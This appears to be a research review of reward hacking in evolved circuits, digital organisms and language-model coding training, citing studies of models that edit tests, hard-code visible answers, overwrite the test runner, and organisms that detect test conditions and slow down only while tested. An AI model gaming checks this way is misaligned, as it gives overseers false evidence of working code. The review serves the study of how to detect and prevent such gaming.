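Whitley and colleagues tried to evolve an oscillator on a modern chip, but their score did not measure whether its pulses were regular. A microcontroller counted how many times per second the output voltage rose past 2 volts, and the score increased as this count approached a target. The winning circuit earned the full score by holding its voltage high and letting it drop briefly at irregular intervals. In later measurements, the count strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

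In a similar case, experimenters capped the processor time a program could use, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs never reached the cap. Programs that fake the timing of GPU benchmarks are a more recent variant.

A learned reward can also fail because it stops changing. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on Atari games, in which a model was trained to predict the reward and then frozen. Agents that kept optimising its predictions eventually achieved high predicted scores and low real ones. A fixed test suite also stays the same while the policy changes.

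### Varying the conditions

Instead of holding the conditions constant, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips of the same model from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly on the others. He called the equipment for controlling these conditions the Evolvatron. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) set out a strategy for evolving robustness to suit the task, the circuit and the chip. Thompson eventually continued evolving the final population from the tone experiment on five chips at the extremes of the conditions he cared about. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases.

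Varying the conditions across trials removes a shortcut only if enough trials use conditions that don't suit it. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.8 under all conditions, while a shortcut scores 1 under conditions that suit it and 0.3 under the rest. If every trial uses the same suitable condition, the shortcut wins. It still wins if a tenth of the trials use unsuitable conditions, because it averages 0.93. If half do, its average falls to 0.65 and the honest solution wins. With these numbers, unsuitable conditions must make up more than about 29% of trials for the honest solution to win. Scoring each candidate by its worst result would be stricter, but if every candidate failed under one condition, they would all look equally bad.

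Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, applied the idea to simulated robots in the 1990s. His "minimal simulations" modelled only the few features of the world that a robot's behaviour should depend on, and varied everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that exploited an unrealistic detail would do well in one trial and badly in the next. In earlier experiments with small wheeled robots, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) found that evolved controllers matched their simulated behaviour most closely when the simulation's noise was realistic, and less closely when there was too much or too little.

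Robotics researchers now call the general method domain randomisation. The idea is that if simulated scenes vary widely enough, a real scene is one more variation. Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate objects using only simulated images with randomised lighting, camera positions and surface textures. Although many of the images looked nothing like a real room, the network located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 centimetres.

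The extra variety requires much more simulated experience. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. This took about 3 years of simulated experience in an ordinary simulation, and about 100 years to reach a similar level with randomised physics and appearance. But on the real hand, the policy trained with randomisation managed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, against none for a policy trained without it. Simulations can run in parallel on many machines, but physical tests are harder to speed up. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds just to load each circuit, and they could not save time by dividing the candidates among identical chips.

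Randomness also helps when the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings, as in some methods for learning from fixed data. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and trained a network on the recordings to predict what would happen next. They then trained a player entirely inside the network's predictions and tested it in the real game. The score was the number of steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

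| Randomness of the predictions | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2,086 | 193 |
| Moderate | 918 | 1,092 |
| Higher | 732 | 753 |

With very low randomness, the monsters in the learned simulator failed to fire. The player scored almost perfectly there but no better than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber also saw players move in ways that made forming fireballs vanish, which the real game did not allow. More randomness made the simulator harder to exploit and raised the real score more than fivefold. Too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the player learned less from it. Finding the best setting required tests in the real game, which a developer limited to a fixed record may not be able to run.

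### Conditions nobody thought to vary

Randomisation protects only against dependence on the factors that someone randomises. Thompson's list included temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing differences, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. Even with only two settings each, these seven factors have 128 combinations, far more than five chips can cover at once. Thompson acknowledged that this made success uncertain, but he hoped a general solution would be easier to evolve than a specialised one. Layzell met a more basic difficulty when he used a mains filter to exclude the interference he knew about, because the circuits used other interference that he was unaware of.

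A single overlooked regularity is sometimes easy to remove once someone notices it. In another case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, researchers evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. Safe and poisonous objects always alternated, so the best networks ignored the objects and reversed their last result. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem. Thompson had avoided the same problem by shuffling his tones.

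Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria had been giving every mutant the same inputs in the test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so fast copiers passed the test and copied at full speed afterwards.

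He then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then still copy faster in the main environment. Repeating the test five times would have cut that chance to about 3%, but organisms that performed the tasks less often would have passed more easily. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked copying rates in the main environment and removed any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

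Ofria's randomised test used the right distribution of inputs but ran each mutant only briefly, whereas the final version measured the behaviour he cared about, where and when it happened. A developer of coding environments can randomise test inputs fairly easily if correct answers are available. Checking a program throughout its working life is much harder and takes too long to do during training.

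### Counting the cases

These case reports don't show how often experiments fail, because people write up the striking cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 "greatest hits" chosen from 90 anecdotes that were solicited through mailing lists. Its contributors write that a mismatch between what they meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people, but this only ranks kinds of surprise and doesn't give the share of experiments that go wrong.

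The studies that report counts have a similar problem. Pan and colleagues found trouble with five of nine rewards, but they had designed all nine to be faulty, so the fraction does not show how often an ordinary reward fails. Layzell's 20 runs come closer to a rate, because he was trying to get a working oscillator every time and succeeded in ten. But Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the other ten were radios, and any figure would apply only to circuits scored for 2 milliseconds in a room full of computers.

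## Experiments on learning from fixed data

The evolved circuits and simulated creatures found their shortcuts by trial and error. A model that learns from fixed data can't experiment, so its hacks have to come from that data or from earlier training. In the experiments so far, the contents of the data have mattered at least as much as the rewards attached to them.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

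A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm keeps a model within the recorded behaviour, whatever the rewards. To see how far this holds in practice, Li and colleagues took standard robotics datasets and replaced the true rewards with wrong ones. Every action earned zero in one version, a random number between 0 and 1 in another, and the negative of its true reward in a third, so that the best actions earned the least. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms.

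One task uses a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward as fast as possible without falling over. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the recorded robots, and better than agents trained only to imitate the recordings. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward.

This works because each recording stops when the robot falls, which gives the algorithm some of the guidance that normally comes from the reward. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about anything the recordings don't cover, including what happens after a fall, so it learns to stay upright even if every reward is zero. The long recordings mostly show good hopping, so staying upright mostly goes with hopping well in these data.

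The effect disappeared when the data lacked this pattern. For a simulated running robot, every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. Agents trained on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. They also did worse than agents trained on true rewards when the datasets mixed the behaviour of many different controllers, because there were many ways to stay within the data and some of them were bad. Results also depended on the algorithm, and conservative Q-learning, a popular method, almost completely failed with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking robot.

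Li and colleagues suggest using wrong rewards as a diagnostic. If a model does nearly as well when trained with zero, random and reversed rewards as with the true ones, then the data mostly determine what it learns. Developers could run the same check on a record of coding attempts.

The result may be worse in coding, because a program that special-cases its tests is recorded as a success, whereas a robot's recording ends early when it falls.

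### A few hacks in the record

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset that looked good but contained a few hacks. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward whenever the test passes, including when it has altered the test or the puzzle. The researchers also checked whether each answer solved the original puzzle, but kept this check out of the reward. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the test but failed this check.

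The record consists of the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, out of about 16,000 by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Developers commonly filter data this way. About 1.2% of the kept attempts, or roughly 190, were hacks. The model hadn't been asked to hack, but occasionally did so when it couldn't find a correct answer.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight smaller models by live reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then took models that had not learned to hack, trained them to imitate the record, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They also made smaller records of 2,000 examples with higher shares of hacks. The table gives the approximate share of attempts that were hacks after reinforcement learning. A number such as 7B in a model's name is its size in billions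 of parameters, and a dash means they give no figure.

| Model | 1.2% hacks in 15,599 examples | 5% hacks in 2,000 examples | 10% or 20% hacks in 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | over 96% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | over 96% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | near zero | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | under 20% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | under 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 19% | 45–52% |
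| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | – | 40% | 45–52% |

The share of hacks in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after training on 2,000 examples with 100 hacks than on 15,599 examples with about 190. Models also differed widely, and Khalifa and colleagues can only guess why. Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking completely, although it is about the same size as the two models that hacked almost every time.

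Imitating a mostly honest record may even reduce hacking in some models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, while the 3B Qwen model in the table hacked 19% of the time after imitating a record with 5% hacks. This reading is tentative because the published comparison has no run on 2,000 clean examples.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) helps explain how live training can turn hacking from a rare behaviour into the dominant one. The expected reward depends only on the share of answers the verifier accepts, whether they are correct or hacks. Suppose a model solves 50% of puzzles and hacks 1%, for an average reward of 0.51. If it changes to solving 10% and hacking 85%, the average rises to 0.95, so training favours the change. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B similarly solved fewer puzzles as they hacked more.

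The record also affected how the models hacked. After imitating it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always altered the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from live training alone, left the test untouched and instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

### Hacking on other coding tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model then judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, such as programs with the visible answers written into them. The hack rate rose from 4% before training to 41% after both stages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning. On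 harder problems from the programming site LeetCode, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

These figures are less exact than the puzzle results, because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers. The effect of the record also can't be determined from the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B result, since that model learned to hack without it. More importantly, the models used a different hack on the new problems. Moving the tests out of reach would have stopped the hack they practised on the puzzles, but they could still have written visible answers into their programs.

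### Cleaning the record

When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the data before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning. The model also ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried. But it could still edit the test, so the specification gap remained. The cleaning removed examples of how to exploit the gap, and two other models had found the exploit without any examples.

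Removing hacks from the data also requires a better check than the one that missed them. This is easy for arithmetic, but for software the only automatic check available is often the same test suite. Rajan's audit found wrong fixes in a public record that its makers had already filtered by test results.

If the data can't be cleaned, a developer can penalize hacks during the live stage. In Countdown-Code, a program could have detected every hack by comparing the files before and after each attempt. The models hacked less elsewhere as the penalty grew, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Strict instructions not to tamper with the test suppressed hacking, but the model also stopped solving puzzles.

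Training data with no hacked solutions can still teach a model to hack. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues generated solutions under a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded the ones that hacked, and trained a model on the rest without that prompt. The model then hacked more often, although every solution it had learned from was correct. They attribute this to the reasoning written alongside the solutions, which still focused on the tests. About half of these reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. A developer who checks only the final programs would miss this reasoning.

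*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined fixed data with live trial and error. It used recorded sessions in which a model wrote a program, received the result of a failing test, and tried again. During training, a model continued one of these sessions by writing a single new program, which hidden tests then scored. This training substantially improved two 8-billion-parameter models.

To test for hacking, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each problem, so that both were wrong. A correct program then appears to fail, and a model that relies on the result may break the program. After training, the number of such errors rose from 61 to 196 in one model and from 229 to 855 in the other. When they added several thousand recorded sessions with deliberately wrong test results to the training data, the numbers fell to 119 and 85, respectively. The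 hidden tests that determined the reward were correct, so the added sessions trained the models to allow for errors in the visible tests.

These are counts, not rates, and a model that writes more correct programs has more of them to spoil, so the initial rise may be exaggerated. The remedy also made one of the models slightly worse on new problems, apparently because it had become slower to act on correct test results.

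### Learning from preferences

Chatbot developers often train on a record of preferences instead of scores. Each entry contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the older approach, the developer first trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the chatbot to maximise that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. β sets the size of the penalty, so a larger β is more conservative.

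Direct preference optimisation combines these steps. For a given reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is already known:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

Turning this around gives the reward that the new policy implies. It is β times the logarithm of the new probability over the starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels. The developer can therefore train the chatbot directly on the preferences, by minimising

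loss = −log σ( β log [new / starting, preferred answer] − β log [new / starting, rejected answer] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts a difference in reward into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With β at 0.31, the new model chooses the higher-reward answer 96% of the time. This falls to 73% with β at 1 and 60% with β at 2.379.

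Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, identify two ways that training on fixed preference data goes wrong when some answers appear in few comparisons. Preferences vary by chance, and people choose the worse of two answers about 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. A poor answer that appears in only one comparison may therefore look good by luck, and training then favours it. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking. In Type II, a good answer that appears in few comparisons looks bad by luck, and training teaches a model that was already choosing it to stop.

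They proved that direct preference optimisation and several related methods suffer from both Type I and Type II hacking. In an example with three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, Type I hacking has at least about a 10% chance of lowering the reward by more than 0.15, whatever the value of β. In a similar example of Type II hacking, training has at least about a 10% chance of making the best available model worse by more than 0.1. Staying close to the starting model does not prevent either type of hacking.

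For Type I, their remedy trains against the least favourable reward that still fits the data, which stops rare answers from gaining much on weak evidence. For Type II, it gradually adjusts the preference labels so that rare comparisons stop affecting the model while common ones still do. In one of four set-ups with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, the combined method won 31.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of answer quality, against 18.5% for direct preference optimisation. It led by 4 to 7 points in the other three. The benchmark doesn't count hacks, so these results are only indirect evidence about hacking.

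Both types differ from the main problem with test suites. The errors Rashidinejad and Tian describe come from chance, so more comparisons of the rare answers would correct them, whereas more data doesn't correct the errors of a thin test suite.

### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking in later live training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation at the three values of β in the example above, then trained each version live on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score from three small reward models, and they measured the share of correct answers separately.

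To measure hacking, they divide the reward-model score and the true accuracy at each step by their starting values, then subtract the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. They add up the positive differences over the whole run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, rising with β.

This is weak evidence. Three totals will fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the order alone cannot support the statistical significance that Sahoo and colleagues report. They give one total for each value of β and no measure of how much it would vary between runs. They also use β to set a penalty during the live stage, so the three versions differed in more than their offline training.

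The gap was negative most of the time. By the paper's definition, this means that accuracy had grown more than the reward score, relative to where each started, which is the opposite of hacking. For the least conservative model, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula divides by the starting value and adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to it to avoid an undefined result. A later accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is about 3 million. If this is what happened, any correct answer would have pushed that model's gap far below zero, where it doesn't count toward the total. That model's total, the lowest of the three, could then be largely an artefact of the formula.

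The paper's explanation also fits its measurements poorly. It argues that conservative training reduces entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over fewer outputs. On this account, those outputs are unlike the reward models' training data, so the reward models disagree about them and are easier to exploit. But the three models had almost the same entropy before live training, between 0.81 and 0.82. The most conservative model's outputs were also closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative model's, with distances of 0.163 and 0.175. The paper also states that entropy cannot rise as β rises, but its appendix proves that entropy cannot fall. In the example with two answers, a larger β made the probabilities more even, which means higher entropy.

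Disagreement between the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. It rose mostly between the two lower values of β, whereas the hacking total rose mostly between the two higher ones. Sahoo and colleagues accept that the result needs testing with more values of β, more models and more tasks. Countdown-Code is much better evidence that training on fixed data can make later hacking worse, but the cause there was hacks in the training data, not conservatism.

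### Training on logged programs

For coding, the most direct use of fixed data is to train on programs that somebody has already run and scored. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mainly to avoid having to generate and test new programs. They used the Python solutions from CodeNet, a public collection of about 14 million solutions to programming problems. A program earned 1 if it passed all its tests, −0.1 if it failed some, −0.5 if it ran too slowly, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it did not compile.

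The algorithm handles programs in groups of four. In its simplest version, it compares each program's reward with the average of the other three and makes the program more likely if its reward is higher, or less likely if it is lower. Suppose two programs in a group passed and two failed some tests. Each passing program has a reward of 1, while the others average about 0.27, and the difference of 0.73 sets how strongly training favors it. If one of the passing programs is a lookup table, training favors it as strongly as a genuine solution.

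The training helped most on hard problems. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate on competition-level problems from 1.42% to 2.67%, while imitating correct programs lowered the rate slightly to 1.38%. The model didn't improve on the easy problems of MBPP. Each run used a single graphics processor and took less than 30 hours.

*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, using 8,321 logged programs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 64% to 79% on MBPP after one pass through the data, but fell to zero by the tenth. Most of the other models also improved and then collapsed. Anand and colleagues found that the models gave the logged programs high probability before training, but that this probability fell during training until the programs no longer resembled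 what the models would write. Replacing the programs with others for the same problems corrected this mismatch and raised the smallest model's best score from 42% to 46%.

The best scores probably overstate how well the method works, because they were chosen from many combinations of settings and stopping points tested on MBPP itself. Some of the gain may also come from learning to answer in the right form rather than from better programming. The smallest model scored zero before training, with output that wasn't valid Python, but Wu and colleagues had measured 36% for an untrained Qwen model of the same size.

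Neither study measured hacking. MBPP's test suites are thin, so a higher pass rate could come partly from wrong programs. CodeNet may be safer than a record of language models' attempts because people wrote its programs, but nobody has checked what share of its accepted solutions are wrong.

The largest model of known size in these language-model experiments had 14 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have trained a large model entirely on logged programs with a known share of false positives and used held-out tests to compare its hacking rate with that of a model trained live against the same tests that scored those programs.

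## Experiments that train on weak and strong test suites

Several groups have trained the same model twice on the same tasks, once against a weak test suite and once against a strong one, and then compared the resulting models on new tasks. In the most careful experiment, the stronger tests made almost no difference to what the model could do, but in others they helped noticeably.

### Three tests against a hundred

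Zhang preregistered the careful experiment, fixing the design, the main analysis and the threshold for success before any results existed. The tasks were 250 problems from MBPP, with about a hundred extra tests for each that a separate project, EvalPlus, had generated automatically. Zhang rewarded one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, for passing the original tests, and another copy for passing the extra ones. Both trained for 400 steps with GRPO, a common method in which the model writes several programs for each task (eight here) and training favours those whose reward is above the group's average. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

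The extra tests replaced the original three. For most MBPP problems, the two sets have no test in common, so a program could pass a hundred tests and still fail the original three. This happened in only 1.4% of the attempts that earned a reward from the extra tests.

Zhang then tested both models on 292 held-out problems, always scoring them with the extra tests. The model trained on the strong suite had a pass rate 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper 95% bound on the loss from training on weak tests was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5. The loss also stayed under that margin for two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. If anything, the scoring favoured the model trained on the strong suite, since it had trained on tests of the same style.

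This is less reassuring than it sounds, because training raised the pass rate by only about 2 points in both cases, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The experiment also couldn't reliably detect a real difference of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

An average could also hide damage on particular problems. For 47 of the held-out MBPP problems, the original tests accepted some wrong programs from the untrained model. Training on the strong suite had an advantage of 1.60 points on these problems and 0.03 on the other 81. But five problems produced 60% of the difference, and with the deepseek model, training on the weak suite did better by 1.39 points on such problems.

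### What the weak tests paid for

The weak suite distorted the reward. The model trained on it collected 8.37 points more reward than the model trained on the strong suite, with no matching gain in ability. False positives (programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones) made up 8.8% of all its attempts and about 15% of those that earned a reward.

A correct program can fail an extra test, because EvalPlus's tests contain errors. Zhang therefore examined all 2,821 false positives from the main model, using written rules that a person approved. Of these, 47.6% were real bugs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the task ruled out, expected a different output convention, or hit a time or memory limit. So about 4% of all attempts earned a reward for code that was definitely wrong, roughly half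 the rate calculated from the raw count.

This audit was exploratory, and its result depends on its rules. The share of real bugs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as Zhang revised the rules, though the revisions could only lower it or leave it unchanged. In the same audit, the share was 45% for the deepseek model and 63% for the Llama model, whose figure Zhang checked least thoroughly.

A check that takes little compute could have identified, before training, the tasks where the reward would often be wrong. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra tests. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other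 tasks. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those suites rank among the worst because of faults in the extra tests.

### Why Zhang infers selection

A model can collect rewards for wrong programs because it learns during training which ones are rewarded and writes more of them, or because it keeps making the mistakes it already made, some of which happen to pass. Zhang concludes that these models kept making their existing mistakes, and calls this selection of existing errors as opposed to learned exploitation.

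False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, no detectable change. If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, that share would be expected to rise. Zhang also took programs from the untrained models and kept only those that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 most persistent sources of false positives, these programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. In the largest source, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating one trick.

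The arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain this. Every program that passes earns the same reward, so training favours a wrong program that passes as strongly as a correct one. Training reinforces wrong programs alone only when every program in the group that passed is a false positive. This happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, so the model could have learned to produce more false positives, but it did not.

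Zhang then ran the two other models for 800 steps, again with a preregistered test for growth, and found none. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a fairly small rise. The Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points, so they are much weaker evidence against growth.

Model size is a bigger uncertainty than training length, since larger models may find hacks that these small ones missed. In Countdown-Code, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters came to hack almost every time, but their training data had shown them how. The MBPP result shows that a weak suite can be fairly harmless, but not that it usually is.

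### Random errors and repeated errors

Training can tolerate substantial random error in the reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with the original tests. Each time a task came up, they decided at random whether to reverse the results for the whole group of programs, counting passes as failures and failures as passes. Zhang cites this work for a tolerance of up to 15%. Plesner and colleagues report average scores within 1 point of error-free training at every error rate they tried up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. They do not claim a general threshold, and their uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

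Reversing a group's results also reverses how strongly training favours or disfavours each program in it. If this happens with probability p, the average effect is

(1 − p) × normal effect − p × normal effect = (1 − 2p) × normal effect

At 20% the average effect is 60% of its normal size and still points the right way. It disappears only at 50%.

The errors of a fixed test suite do not average out in this way, and Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent blind spots.

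They came somewhat closer when they replaced the test runs with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Such a judge's mistakes depend on the program, so it may repeatedly pass the same kind of wrong program. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real test runs. These are single runs, and the judges differed in both accuracy and the kinds of mistakes they made.

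Zhang describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives, unlike random ones, made training plateau at a lower level or collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. This is compatible with the mild result on MBPP. A systematic error in arithmetic may amount to a rule that works on every problem, whereas the gaps in MBPP's test suites differ between problems, so learning one helps the model little.

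### Where stronger tests helped more

The benefit was larger in an experiment on real software projects. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from tasks whose tests accepted a plausible but wrong patch written by a language model, and strengthened each suite until it rejected the shortcuts that had passed. The reference solution still had to pass, and every added check had to follow from the issue or from the software's established public behaviour, so that the tests would not reject a correct fix just because it differed from the reference. This worked for 92% of the suites.

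They trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. On 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a vetted part of SWE-bench, the untrained model solved about 47%. After 200 steps with the strengthened tests it solved 59.1%. With the original tests it never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

The model looked worse during training with the strengthened tests. Liu and colleagues counted a task as mastered, and stopped using it, once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250 the model had mastered 29.0% of its tasks with the strengthened tests and 40.9% with the original ones. They use the difference to estimate how much of the mastery was false. Some of the difference may instead come from strengthened tests that reject correct patches. Permanently removing mastered tasks probably made weak tests more harmful, because a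 task could leave training before the model had learned to fix the problem.

Several things could explain why the effect was larger than in Zhang's experiment. Liu and colleagues selected tasks for having weak tests, whereas Zhang's check flagged under a third of the MBPP tasks. Their model was also larger, their tasks were longer, and their new tests targeted particular wrong patches. However, most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* come from a single seed, and the problems used for scoring were also used in choosing which version of the model to report.

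Aiming tests at likely mistakes seems to matter a lot. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) built tests for programming-contest problems in three stages. A language model first wrote about ten small inputs per problem directly. It then wrote programs that generated larger random inputs or, for problems with only a few possible answers, inputs leading to each answer. Finally, it described bad solutions, such as a slow search through every possibility, and wrote programs that generated inputs to make them fail. The expected outputs came from solutions written by people.

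They ran these tests and those of two older datasets on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They used the contest sites' own tests and verdicts to determine which programs were actually correct.

| Tests | Share of accepted programs that were correct | Share of correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs written directly by a language model | 42% | 92% |
| The same plus generated random inputs | 65% | 92% |
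| The same plus inputs aimed at bad solutions | 79% | 92% |
| TACO (older dataset) | 61% | 79% |
| CodeContests (older dataset) | 52% | 86% |

Each kind of input caught wrong programs that the others had missed, and rejected almost no correct ones. But on the hardest problems, 44% of the programs that passed the full set were still wrong.

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, using either the TACO tests or their own stronger tests. They gave each model ten tries at each of 105 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The untrained model solved 59 problems at least once, the TACO version 60 and the version trained on the stronger tests 68. The success rates on a single try were 38.5%, 37.0% and 39.4%, in the same order. Compared with the TACO tests, the stronger tests therefore led to 8 more solved problems over ten tries but very little gain on a single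 try. Each suite was used for one training run.

The number of tests differed between those two runs. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) controls for this by using 16 tests per problem, drawn either from the original sets or from newly generated ones. The generated tests gave better results on LiveCodeBench, but the two sets of 3,000 training problems went through separate filters, so they may not have been equally useful. Variety among the tests also appears to matter. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the tests in one large contest dataset were so alike that they limited training, and that replacing them with about 200 more varied tests per problem substantially reduced false positives.

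Stronger tests can also reject good programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a hard problem on which generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. Some of the rejected solutions may have been wrong, since a manual review suggested that the original tests had missed many of the problem's subtleties. The developers limited how many correct solutions a new suite could reject.

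### Tests that the model can read or replace

Adding tests does little good if the model can read or replace them, as the sorting example showed. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP and other problems. The MBPP prompts included the tests that determined the reward, as is customary for that dataset, and the model learned to copy them into its answer. It passed the tests on 92.0% of 500 new MBPP problems, whose prompts also included the tests, but a language-model judge rated only 1.8% of its answers as both correct and soundly reasoned.

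Zimmer and colleagues studied how to train a small model with the help of a larger one, and their remedies kept the small model's output close to what the larger one would write.

| Training | Passed the tests | Passed and judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from tests only | 92.0% | 1.8% |
| Reward with a weak penalty for departing from the larger model | 74.4% | 14.4% |
| Reward with a stronger penalty | 50.4% | 34.0% |
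| Reward with a strict limit on departures | 45.6% | 34.2% |

The pass rate fell by half as the share of sound answers rose, so choosing a model by pass rate alone would have meant choosing the worst one. The exact figure of 1.8% depends on the judge, which the researchers checked against a person only on mathematics. But the copying clearly happened, and hidden tests would probably have exposed it. *Klear-CodeTest* avoids an extreme version of the problem by dropping any training problem whose only test also appears in its prompt.

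Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained Qwen3-4B in another environment, built from LeetCode problems, where the model's answer could replace the function that ran the tests. After 80 steps of training, 24% of the model's attempts passed only because of the replacement. With no countermeasure, the figure rose to 53% over the next 40 steps.

### A strong check on some of the passes

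Running the real tests where the model can't replace them would expose these hacks, but in other settings a reliable check may be too slow or expensive to run on every attempt. Li and colleagues tested whether it is enough to run the reliable check on only some of the attempts that pass the weak one. They started from the model that was hacking 24% of the time, trained it for 40 more steps, and penalized every hack they caught. The table shows how often the model hacked in the last ten steps.

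| Passes that received the strong check | Attempts that were hacks |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| About a third, chosen individually at random | 46–56% |
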